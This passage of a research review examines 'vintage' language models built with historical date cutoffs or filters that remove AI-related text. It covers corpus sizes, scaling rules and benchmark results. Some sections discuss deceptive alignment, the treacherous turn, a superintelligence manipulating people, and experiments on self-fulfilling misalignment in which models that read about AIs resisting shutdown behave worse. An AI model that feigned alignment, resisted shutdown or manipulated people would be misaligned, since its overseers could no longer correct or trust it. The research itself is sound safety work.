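A cutoff at the start of 2020 removes much less. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had already described the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. In 2017, researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a method for training AI systems on human judgments of their behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over 2019, citing worries about misuse. A 2019 paper by Hubinger and others explained how a model might pretend to share its developers' goals during training. Years of blog posts and forum arguments about these topics were also online.

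The cutoff does keep out GPT-3, ChatGPT, everything people wrote about them, and the chatbot conversations that millions of people have since posted online. It also keeps out most machine-written text. The web of 2019 already had plenty of automatic translation and spam, as well as company earnings reports that news agencies produced from templates and samples from GPT-2, but very little of this could pass for skilled human work.

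| Cutoff | Idea of a thinking or rebellious machine | How people build and test modern AI | Text by AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Yes, mostly as satire (Butler) | Nothing, beyond Babbage's mechanical designs | None |
| End of 1930 | Yes, with a robot revolt (Čapek) | Nothing | None |
| 1970 | Yes, including machines cleverer than people and the problem of controlling them (Good) | Early neural networks and game-playing programs | Traces, such as ELIZA's replies |
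| Start of 2020 | Yes, including AIs that feign good behaviour (Bostrom) | Most of the foundations, including transformers and GPT-2 | A little, mostly of poor quality |

The purpose of the cutoff determines which change between neighbouring rows matters most. If the main concern is machine-written text, a 2020 cutoff provides most of the benefit and keeps the corpus modern. Training a model with no technical grounds for expecting AI requires a cutoff before the Second World War. No cutoff that leaves enough English text to train on removes the idea of AI.

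### Removing AI from modern text instead

The other way to get such a model is to keep modern text and filter out the parts that involve AI. A filter can remove text that an AI wrote or text about AI. If it removes only AI-written text, the model can still learn about AI from what people have written, while removing only text about AI leaves in AI-written text on other subjects, such as recipes and product descriptions.

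Hubinger and colleagues consider removing AI-written text from training data, under the heading "Learn cameras that remove AI outputs". A model's "camera" is the procedure behind its training text. If that procedure always excludes AI writing, the model might learn that the camera records only the human parts of the world. The model would still learn from countless references that AIs exist, but would never predict that one wrote the document in front of it. The plan depends on the model learning how its data was filtered, which developers usually want a model to ignore.

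One objection to filtering out AI-written documents is that the filter has to be nearly perfect, because a single AI-written document in the corpus contradicts the rule that no such document ever appears. For example, suppose a corpus has 400 million documents, AIs wrote 1% of them, and the filter finds 98% of those. About 80,000 AI-written documents would remain, which is plenty for a model to learn from.

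Even with a perfect filter, a model might learn the wrong lesson, since nobody understands how models generalise about the way people collected their training data. It could learn that AIs never write anything, or that they write only on websites outside the corpus. An imperfect filter makes this worse because it removes the obvious machine text and leaves the machine text that passes for human work. A model trained on what is left might correctly learn that its data includes AI writing that is good enough to escape notice, which is close to the belief that developers were trying to prevent.

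Hubinger and colleagues' last objection, which they call perhaps the most fatal, is that a malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants. The resulting documents would satisfy any rule requiring a human author. A historical cutoff such as 1930 avoids this problem in the training text, because no AI existed then to manipulate anyone. The objection applies again when a vintage model has to predict text from a year for which its training text doesn't rule out such an AI.

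### How well a filter removes a subject

The evidence on filtering by subject is better, though the most careful test concerned biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep knowledge useful for biological weapons out of models that anyone can download and modify. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some on the full text and some on filtered text.

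Their strictest filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from scientific papers on the unwanted topics. It discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main corpus. In tests on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the ones it should have caught. But in the test set that included ordinary web pages, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were about the unwanted subject. A less strict version passed the flagged documents to a second, trained classifier, which cleared many of the harmless ones.

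The filter worked well, though its measured effect depends on the test. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%, where guessing would give 25%. In a harder version, the model did not see the options together and was scored on the probability it assigned to each answer separately. There the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strictly filtered one 24%, which is no better than chance. When the options appear together, a model can often guess from their form without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set of questions, and 405 of them were removed because three other models answered them correctly without seeing the question.

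The filtered models' average score on general tests fell by about half a percentage point with the strictest filter and rose by nearly two points with some of the gentler ones. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models further on some 300 million tokens about the missing subject. They found it far harder to teach these models the subject than to bring it back in models that had learned it and then been trained to suppress it. One such suppression method stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. This supports the view that leaving a subject out of the training data works better than trying to remove the knowledge later.

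The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. They did well on a thousand questions the team wrote from the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A vintage model should have the same weakness if someone puts a page on neural networks in its prompt, because a model can use a passage without having read about its subject before.

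Earlier work on filtering out toxic language had produced less encouraging results, and filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a few documents, and a model that never sees them can't work it out. A tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, needs no precise knowledge and can come from almost anywhere in the corpus. They haven't tested this hypothesis directly.

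A filter should probably be good at removing technical knowledge of AI but poor at removing the idea of a hostile machine. Instructions for training a transformer appear in a fairly narrow set of modern documents with a distinctive vocabulary, whereas stories about a clever creation turning on its maker are widespread, and many contain no machine. A historical cutoff also removes the technical knowledge more effectively than the idea, for much the same reason.

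### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Tice and colleagues applied a filter of this sort to text about AI to test for self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that a model trained on text about AIs behaving badly will behave badly itself when asked to be an AI. The proposed mechanism is that models learn general statements in training, such as "AIs resist being shut down", and then act on them in quite different settings. O'Brien worked on both this project and the biology one, and the unfiltered model used for comparison began as a copy of the biology team's, with different text in the last stage of training.

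The researchers compiled their list of terms by hand and tested it on 529 labelled documents, of which 230 described hostile AIs or other intelligent beings in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while discarding less than a tenth of the corpus. Some terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "transformer", were enough on their own to remove a document. Otherwise, a document had to contain both a word such as "robot" and a word such as "kills" or "manipulates". The filter removed a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking, in which a guest remarked that people would inevitably go to war with any other species as clever as they are. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they think the list is too crude for a commercial model.

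A list like this would presumably catch *R.U.R.*, which often mentions robots and killing, but it might well miss Butler, who wrote only about machines. It also doesn't take into account who wrote a document, so it doesn't solve the problem of machine-written text.

The filtered base model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one, but part of the gap may come from a preference for one answer position. The researchers asked each question with the two answers in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. Their unfiltered model had the strongest position preference, which would push its score up towards 50% whatever it had read about AI. They also trained only one model on each version of the corpus, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary by chance.

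Two further models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus artificial documents. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote nearly 3,000 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well, and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included news stories, research papers and film plots. Because they depict situations like those in the test, results on those questions are weak evidence about general behaviour. No documents covered the 1,503 questions based on a textbook, so these allow a fairer comparison. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the textbook questions, before and after all four models received the same post-training.

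| Training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 40% | 39% |
| Filtered | 22% | 26% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 40% | 19% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 6% | 10% |

The third row is surprising because, after post-training, the model that had read millions of extra documents about misbehaving AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the model that had read almost nothing about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour before post-training can steer it away, which fits what O'Brien and colleagues say about tendencies. But the result is fragile, since the rate of misaligned choices after post-training was above 40% when the same kind of documents came only near the end of pretraining.

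Ignorance of AI seems to help a vintage model at first, but it might leave post-training with less to build on. A small amount of text late in training had a large effect on the base models, so modern examples that slip into the last stages of training a vintage model may matter more than the same number of stray documents scattered through its corpus. The filtered model didn't stay completely ignorant of AI, because all four models received the same post-training examples, including about 300,000 conversations between people and a chatbot.

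Ignorance of AI also did not protect the models from another cause of misbehaviour. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues trained their four models on subtly harmful medical advice, risky financial tips and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and all four became broadly misaligned. After training on the medical advice, the filtered model wrote that society should strictly enforce gender roles and that men should make most of the decisions. Producing this view required no stories about AI, and a corpus from before 1931 contains a great deal of similar opinion.

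The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs has the best scores in the table, even though AI systems wrote all of those documents. This is hard to square with the predictor argument, because Hubinger and colleagues warn elsewhere in their paper that training a predictor on AI output raises the probability it assigns to an AI author. That may not matter if the AI author it predicts is benevolent. Hubinger and colleagues also propose a remedy that allows for a predictor sometimes imitating an AI and aims to make a well-meaning AI the most likely one, for example with a prompt that describes laboratories cooperating on careful methods. They would use this only as a backstop, because it requires a good idea of what a safe AI would look like, and anyone who had that could build one directly.

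### Choosing between a date and a filter

Filtering out text about AI has the advantage of keeping most of the corpus. About 450 billion of the 500 billion tokens in the main corpus that Tice and colleagues used survived the filter. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. The filtered model also knew about antibiotics, satellites and the rest of the twentieth century, all of which a 1930 cutoff would remove along with AI.

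Filtering leaves more uncertainty about what remains in the corpus than a date cutoff does. A filter's makers can count the documents it removed, but they can only estimate what it missed, and even text that never mentions AI can contain hints of it. A 2024 newspaper with no articles about AI still reports on chip factories, electricity demand and Nvidia's share price. A model may or may not be able to put such hints together, but a corpus from 1930 doesn't contain them. A date cutoff also excludes machine-written text much more easily, because no chatbot could write an essay in 1930, or even in 2015. A filter has to rely on detection software, which must keep up with AI systems that write better every year.

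Developers could also combine a cutoff with a filter. A cutoff at the start of 2020 would remove nearly all convincing machine-written text, and a filter could then remove most of the technical writing about AI and the more obvious fiction about it. The model would lose far less knowledge than with a 1930 cutoff, since it would still know about computers and nearly a century of science that talkie lacks. But it would be a poor choice for predicting alignment research, because the filter would have removed the earlier work in that field.

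## How much text exists from before each cutoff, and how large a model can it train?

How early a cutoff can be depends on how much text has survived. Large models learn from trillions of tokens, and for cutoffs before the web, nearly all of the text has to come from scans of paper kept in libraries. Published figures for historical text range from a few billion tokens to more than a trillion. They are hard to compare because some are for raw scanned text and others are for cleaned text. The largest is an estimate of text that nobody has yet gathered in one place.

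### Text from before 1931

The best-documented source is Harvard's library, where Google began scanning books in 2006. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 of these volumes, all of which they believe to be out of copyright. The text, including scanning errors, comes to 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. This count depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. For the whole collection, including volumes they did not release, GPT-4o's tokenizer gives 248 billion tokens and Mixtral's gives 312 billion. Two corpora whose published token counts differ by a quarter may therefore contain the same amount of text.

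Filtering removes most of this text. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues kept only English books from 1700 to 1913 with an OCR quality score above 92, and cut stray paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters. That left 52.7 billion tokens, a little over a fifth of the original. They added nine smaller collections, including parliamentary debates and trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, but these make up only 2.3% of the final 54 billion tokens. The model therefore learns about the world before 1914 mostly from books that Harvard's librarians chose to keep, which lean towards American publishers.

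That corpus lacks newspapers. American Stories, a 2023 dataset by Dell and colleagues, contains articles from nearly 20 million scanned pages of American newspapers, or tens of billions of words at a few thousand words a page. In *GPT-1905*, mhla reports training a model on about 40 billion tokens from Institutional Books and American Stories combined, with a cutoff just before Einstein's papers of 1905.

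For talkie, Levine and colleagues gathered books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They filtered out documents that showed signs of a later date, then trained on 260 billion tokens of English. They made a preliminary estimate that the corpus could grow to well over a trillion tokens. That figure is probably not for English alone, since they also want to add other languages.

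A rough calculation suggests that a trillion tokens is a reasonable estimate. HathiTrust, a digital library shared by American universities, has about 18 million scanned volumes, of which roughly 7 million are out of copyright. If these average about 246,000 tokens each, as Harvard's do, they contain 1.7 trillion tokens. But that total includes many languages, copies of the same book from several libraries, and government publications from after 1930. It also includes much of the Harvard collection, so the totals for HathiTrust and Harvard cannot be added together. Common Corpus, a 2025 collection by Langlais and colleagues, has hundreds of billions more tokens from old books and newspapers in many languages, but it also partly overlaps with these collections.

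Whether researchers can get a text can matter as much as whether it exists. Kocur left HathiTrust out of his Polish corpus because bulk downloads require a signed agreement, which anyone repeating his work would also need. He also left out the Polish National Library, which has the best newspapers of the period, because its text was behind a login when he was collecting. Cargnelutti and colleagues first released their dataset for noncommercial use only, and shared the page images only with researchers and libraries that asked. Anyone who wants to transcribe the books again with better software needs those images.

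Kocur's corpus also shows how little text is available in a smaller language. The Internet Archive lists about 358,000 Polish items from 1800 to 1918. He ran his search until it returned nothing new, and after cleaning and removing duplicates he had 6.7 billion tokens. He regards the Archive's list as the ceiling for a corpus of this kind, though more digitisation would raise it. The token count also overstates the corpus's size relative to English, because his 3.1 billion Polish words came to more than two tokens each, while the same number of English words would make about 4 billion tokens.

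| Collection | Tokens | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional Books | 242 billion | Raw text, all languages and dates |
| TypewriterLM's corpus | 54 billion | Cleaned English, 1700–1913 |
| GPT-1905's corpus | about 40 billion | English used in training, to 1905 |
| talkie's corpus | 260 billion | Filtered English used in training, to 1930 |
| talkie's possible corpus | over 1 trillion | Builders' preliminary estimate |
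| Ranke-4B's collection | 600 billion | Dated text, of which each model used 80 billion |
| Kocur's corpus | 6.7 billion | Cleaned Polish, 1800–1918 |

Ranke-4B is a series of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Its builders may have had more text from before 1913 than the 80 billion tokens they used. A common rule for matching text to model size, explained below, gives exactly 80 billion tokens for a model with 4 billion parameters, so they may have stopped there.

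### Most old text is from a few decades

Cargnelutti and colleagues found a usable publication date for 729,604 of Harvard's volumes, about two thirds of the total. Of these, 89% date from between 1820 and 1920, and 54% from the thirty years between 1880 and 1910. The undated third includes periodicals, because a catalogue often gives the years over which a periodical ran rather than the date of each volume. (Such entries can also mislead a date filter, which a later section covers.)

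The amount of text depends heavily on the cutoff. Moving the cutoff from 1910 back to 1880 removes 393,878 dated volumes, or about 90 billion tokens in all languages at the collection's average length. Moving it forward from 1920 to 1930 adds little from the collection, since only 11% of the dated volumes come from before 1820 or after 1920. Much of Talkie's text from the 1920s had to come from elsewhere.

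Most of the tokens in TypewriterLM's corpus come from the nineteenth century, so although the model has a 1913 cutoff, most of its training text was already old by then. A researcher who wants a model to reflect the outlook of a particular year may need to give more weight to text from close to that year, which further reduces the effective size of the corpus.

Corpora of text from before 1800 are very small. The standard corpus of Polish from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries has 13.5 million tokens, one five-hundredth the size of Kocur's. It is far cleaner than a scanned corpus, because linguists chose and annotated its texts by hand.

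### The copyright line at the end of 1930

US copyright on works published in 1930 expired after 95 years, on 1 January 2026. Talkie's cutoff follows from this. Willison has long wanted what he calls "vegan models", trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text, and he gives the current dividing line between out-of-copyright and copyrighted text as 1 January 1931. The line moves forward one year every January, so books from 1970 will become free to copy in 2066.

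Copyright restricts sharing text more clearly than it restricts training on it. In June 2025 an American federal judge ruled that Anthropic did not need authors' permission to train its models on books it had bought and scanned, because this was fair use. The ruling comes from one court, and the law is not settled. A company with enough money could rely on the ruling to scan a library of books from the 1950s and train on them, but it could not publish the resulting corpus, so outsiders would have no way to check the text for leakage.

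Some text from after 1930 is also out of copyright. Federal government publications have no copyright in the United States. Works published before 1964 needed a copyright renewal after 28 years, and the owners of most of them never applied for one, but someone has to check the records title by title. Works published from 1964 on need no renewal application, so almost all commercial publications from those years are still in copyright. Newspapers are the main exception to the shortage of text from after 1930. The newspaper dataset American Stories supplied text for the small StoriesLM models, whose cutoffs go up to 1963.

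As a result, little text is available from between 1931 and the rise of the web. A 1970 cutoff falls in the middle of this gap. A model with that cutoff might interest safety researchers because it would be trained on text about the problem of controlling machines but not about modern methods of building them. Even researchers who use copyrighted text find little that is already digital. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) started their yearly series with 7 billion curated tokens from before 2000, about as much as Kocur found in nineteenth-century Polish.

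Evans is more hopeful about these decades. In *Vintage Large Language Models* he argues that much of the best text, such as scientific papers and encyclopedias, exists for 1990, 1950 and even 1900. Casual writing like Reddit threads is missing, but he thinks it matters less for forecasting or invention. He sees a more serious loss in earlier periods, which is practical engineering knowledge that nobody wrote down, and suggests recovering part of it from pictures of old machines and buildings. His argument addresses whether the text exists, but for the mid-twentieth century the harder problem is getting it in a form that model builders are allowed to use.

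### Web text from before 2020

For cutoffs since about 2013, builders can use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has been copying web pages for more than a decade and dates each copy. The collection date is a safe basis for a cutoff because a page collected in 2015, for example, cannot contain news from 2016. The page may be much older than that date, as Yan and colleagues point out, and could have been online since the 1990s.

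Yan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of these pages that favours educational writing. It gave them about 100 billion tokens for each year of collection from 2013 to 2024, and each DatedGPT model trained on about that amount. The seven years from 2013 to 2019 would therefore provide about 700 billion tokens of this quality.

FineWeb is less selective and much larger, with about 15 trillion tokens at its release in 2024. If those tokens were spread evenly over the years, about 9 trillion would come from before 2020. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the archive's output varied from year to year. FineWeb was also deduplicated within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stayed online for five years can appear many times. Kelly and colleagues trained PIT-4B on only a trillion FineWeb tokens, in date order.

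Evans says that a model might need 50 trillion words. That is about 67 trillion tokens at the usual ratio for English, or more than 250 times the text talkie was trained on. The trillion tokens the talkie team hopes for would be about 67 times too small. Web text from before 2020 is about seven times too small, though the shortfall is less if the model trains on the same text more than once.

### From tokens to parameters

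A given amount of computing can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. They found that model size and text should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after a model they built to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing.

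Hoffmann and colleagues described a model's average error in predicting text with an equation of the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters stand for constants that they fitted to their results. E is the error that would remain with unlimited text and an unlimited model. Adding parameters shrinks the middle term but leaves the last one as it was. For a historical corpus, D has a limit, so the last term sets a floor that no larger model can get under.

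The cost of training follows from the same two numbers. For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. This gives

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total number of operations. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and read 260 billion tokens, which is exactly 20 per parameter, so its training took about 2 × 10²² operations. If a builder always follows the rule, N is D/20 and the cost becomes 0.3 × D². Ten times as much text then supports a model ten times as large, at a hundred times the cost.

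| Text read | Tokens | Parameters under the rule | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocur's corpus, once | 6.7 billion | 0.34 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| TypewriterLM's corpus, once | 54 billion | 2.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| talkie's training text | 260 billion | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| A trillion historical tokens, once | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| A trillion historical tokens, four times | 4 trillion | 200 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
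| Web text to 2019, once | about 9 trillion | 450 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Evans's 50 trillion words | about 67 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

Most builders of historical models have stayed close to the rule. Kocur's largest model has 349 million parameters, almost exactly what his corpus supports in one pass. He notes that the one million words of hand-annotated Polish from the same period would support only about a hundred thousand parameters. TypewriterLM is the exception, with 7.24 billion parameters when the rule gives 2.7 billion for its corpus. Luo and colleagues compensated by training on the corpus for more than two passes, which brought the total to 19 tokens per parameter.

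The economists' models, trained on web text, far exceed the rule's ratio of tokens to parameters. DatedGPT was trained on about 77 tokens per parameter and PIT-4B on about 250, which is normal for modern models. Training a small model on this much text takes more compute than the rule recommends, but the finished model takes less compute to run, and builders with trillions of tokens have enough text to do it. By the formula, PIT-4B took slightly more compute to train than talkie, which has three times as many parameters.

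### What a trillion tokens would buy

A trillion tokens, each read once, would support about as much computing as GPT-3 used. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Levine and colleagues think a trillion tokens should be enough for a model like GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. That claim probably depends on reading the text several times, or on improvements in training methods since 2022. A model also learns less per token from text full of scanning errors, so a trillion historical tokens are equivalent to fewer than a trillion tokens from the web.

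Four passes would raise the total to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). A vintage model trained on a trillion tokens could therefore use a little under a quarter of GPT-4's computing, or about one hundredth of Grok 4's, before it ran short of text. The comparison with Grok 4 is somewhat unfair because xAI spent much of that computing on training by trial and error after pretraining, which needs little new text.

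These estimates measure computing, not ability. DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the four-pass ceiling. But it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of modern text. A vintage model could use as much computing, but it would have only about a fifteenth as much distinct text, none of it about programming.

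A cutoff at the start of 2020 removes most of this problem. One pass over 9 trillion tokens would take slightly more computing than training GPT-4 did, so for most present-day purposes the obstacle to a 2020 model is money, not text. Evans put the cost of a state-of-the-art training run at more than $200 million. That is a lot for a model built without knowledge of recent years, though he points out that it is small compared with the world's spending on science.

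### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more training out of a limited corpus is to train on it more than once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in about 400 training runs on web text, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. With up to four passes, they found almost no difference between repeated text and the same amount of new text. Each further pass helped less, and eventually more passes added nothing.

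They fitted a formula for what repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of new text that would have had the same effect. The constant R*, estimated at about 15, controls how fast repeated text loses its value.

| Passes | Worth in new text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 times the corpus |
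| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 7.8 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| No limit | 16 times |

By this formula, Luo and colleagues lost very little by repeating their corpus. They trained on it 2.59 times, for a total of 140 billion tokens, which is equivalent to about 135 billion tokens of new text. The formula also implies that a trillion tokens, however often they are repeated, can never be equivalent to more than 16 trillion new ones. That is about a quarter of what Evans asks for, and getting near it would take dozens of passes.

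It is less certain that the formula holds for scanned text, because a model that reads the same page ten times has ten chances to memorise its misprints. The most relevant evidence is from Kocur, who trained models of 47, 107 and 349 million parameters on the same corpus and saved copies after one pass and after two. Adding parameters improved the models about twice as much as the second pass did. This fits the Chinchilla rule, since the corpus had 143 tokens for every parameter of the smallest model, which was too small to make full use of even one pass. But going from 107 to 349 million parameters also tripled the computation, while a second pass only doubled it. The result shows that his small models needed more parameters, but it is weak evidence about whether repetition would help a model that is already too large for its corpus.

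He and colleagues trained ChronoBERT with more than 70 passes over their text from before 2000. ChronoBERT learns by filling in hidden words, and the training software hides different words each time, so the same sentence gives the model a new exercise. A model that generates text always has the same task, to predict the next token, so it probably learns less from a seventieth pass than ChronoBERT does.

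Newer work suggests that the limit comes partly from the usual training settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how good a model they could train on only 200 million tokens if computing were unlimited. With the standard settings, extra passes and extra parameters eventually made the models worse, because they memorised the text. Much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising, fixed this. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, these changes gave the same result as the standard method with about five times as much text. The experiment was too small to assume that this gain would carry over to a corpus a thousand times larger, but if it did, it would help vintage models more than almost any search for new documents.

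### Paraphrases by a vintage model

Another way to get more training out of a corpus is to have a language model reword it. A model may learn a fact better from several sentences that express it than from one sentence read several times. Moonshot AI tested this in 2025 on encyclopedia text for its model Kimi K2. The model answered 29% of a set of short factual questions correctly after one pass over ten rewordings of the text, compared with 24% after ten passes over the original.

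A modern paraphraser could introduce modern facts and phrases into every document it rewrites for a vintage model. Evans suggests training a weak model on clean text from before 1900, having it paraphrase that text, and then using the result to train a better model with the same cutoff. The better model could then take over the paraphrasing, and so on.

Luo and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, but for post-training. They trained their 1913 model to write questions that fit existing passages from its corpus, and kept 287,860 question-answer pairs. The answers stayed close to the wording of the period sources, so the model's mistakes could affect only the questions. They still relied on a modern model to remove bad pairs. A vintage model that rewrote whole documents would have no such protection. If it rewrote a passage on chemistry incorrectly, the error would enter the next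 model's training text alongside the original.

Paraphrasing also can't add knowledge that the corpus lacks. It might help a model learn more from a rare chemistry textbook, but it can't replace the textbooks that no library scanned.

The safety argument for vintage models makes self-paraphrase even less attractive, because one reason to choose an early cutoff is that no AI wrote any of the text. With ten paraphrases of each document, more than 90% of the corpus would be machine-written. The paraphrases would come from a weak model with no knowledge of modern AI, so it probably wouldn't have planted anything in them. But the new model could learn to recognise machine writing, which would give it some evidence that machines write. Builders who care about this might prefer to use their compute for more passes over the original text.

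### One run with several cutoffs

A researcher who wants models for many dates is also limited by computing. DatedGPT's twelve separate training runs took about 24,000 hours of processor time in total. Splitting a single run takes less computing. In Evans's example, a builder trains a model on text up to 2021 and then makes two copies. One copy trains on the text up to 2021 again, while the other trains on text from 2022 to 2024, so the training before the split is done only once.

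He and colleagues built ChronoGPT in roughly this way. After training the first model, they continued the same run on about 65 billion tokens of text from 2000 to 2024 and saved a copy for each year. Kelly and colleagues saved one for each month.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, complicates this. Builders usually lower it gradually towards zero because small final steps improve the finished model, but the model then learns poorly from new text. Kocur used a schedule that could avoid this problem by keeping the rate constant for most of the run and lowering it only in a short final phase. He saved copies of his models from just before that phase. A builder could save such a copy at each cutoff date, lower the rate on that copy to finish its training, and continue the main run at the constant rate.

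Training in date order can also make a model forget what it learned early on. *TiC-LM*, a 2025 study of how to keep models up to date, tested remedies on 114 successive releases of Common Crawl. On general web text, the best method mixed a fixed share of older text into each new batch and started each round of training with a lower learning rate than the last. It did about as well as retraining from scratch each time, with 2.6 times less compute. Mixing in older text doesn't violate a cutoff, because it adds nothing written later.

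In a single run, the later models are trained on more text as well as more recent text. This is a problem for research on lookahead bias. If the 2024 model forecasts better than the 2013 one, the cause could be that its training text included the outcome, or simply that it had more training. DatedGPT avoids this problem by using separate runs of equal length.

The method suits historical cutoffs less well, because every copy has the same number of parameters. If half of talkie's 260 billion tokens date from after 1880, a copy made at the 1880 cutoff would have 13 billion parameters but would have trained on only 130 billion tokens, half of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. A separate model with 6.5 billion parameters would make better use of the same text and would take a quarter of the compute used to train talkie.

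## How much capability does a historical cutoff cost?

The fairest way to measure how much capability a cutoff removes is to train two models that differ only in their training text. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with its modern twin, which has the same design and training compute but was trained on FineWeb. On standard tests, the two scored about the same on language understanding and numeracy, but talkie scored well below its twin on knowledge.

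Many of the knowledge questions concerned things that happened or became known after 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed these, the gap between the models roughly halved. The rest comes from questions that someone in 1930 could have answered, so talkie could in principle have learned the answers from its corpus.

The smaller gap is what matters to a historian who wants a model that answers like a well-read person from 1930. Someone who wants help with present-day research should expect the full gap, because the questions that Levine and colleagues removed as unfair cover things the model would need to know for that work.

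A historical cutoff also limits how much text is available for further training, which a comparison at equal compute doesn't measure. The twin was trained on less than 2% of FineWeb, so its builders could keep improving it for a long time by training it on more. Talkie's builders hope to find about four times as much text as they have used.

### Scores on school science and everyday scenes

Luo and colleagues gave the same three tests to most of the historical models and to two ordinary models. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge consist of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The Challenge set contains questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched for matching sentences, and the other counted which words tend to occur together. Each HellaSwag question describes an everyday scene, such as someone washing a dog, and offers four ways it might continue. One is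 the real continuation, and a language model wrote the other three.

A base model can take these tests without having learned to answer questions. The testing software computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. Random guessing would score about 25% on each of the three tests.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
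|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

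Talkie has more than eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the model that OpenAI released in 2019. It also trained on 260 billion tokens, compared with roughly 10 billion (about 40 gigabytes of web text) for GPT-2. Talkie beats GPT-2 XL on both science tests but only just matches it on HellaSwag.

TypewriterLM's score on ARC-Challenge is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-2 XL's, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of "nontrivial reasoning capability". That interpretation is generous, because both models score close to chance. With 1,172 questions, luck alone could move a guesser's score about 2.5 points in either direction, and TypewriterLM is only 2.9 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The three smaller historical models scored slightly below it.

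The table cannot show how much any particular cutoff date reduces capability, because the models differ in many other ways. Talkie's cutoff is 17 years later than TypewriterLM's, but its training also took more than three times as much compute, and its corpus includes newspapers and patents. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took around forty times as much compute as training talkie, so part of Qwen3-4B's lead comes from more training.

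### Less text and worse text

Talkie and its modern twin were trained on the same amount of text, so the quantity of data cannot explain why Talkie performs worse. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the mix of subjects in old libraries both contribute.

Scanning errors can be severe. In the copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that Levine and colleagues show as an example, "the people" has become "^he people", "Emerald City" ends in a string of punctuation marks, and some lines make no sense. When a model is trained to predict the next token in such text, part of its training goes to predicting the errors, which leaves less for the original words.

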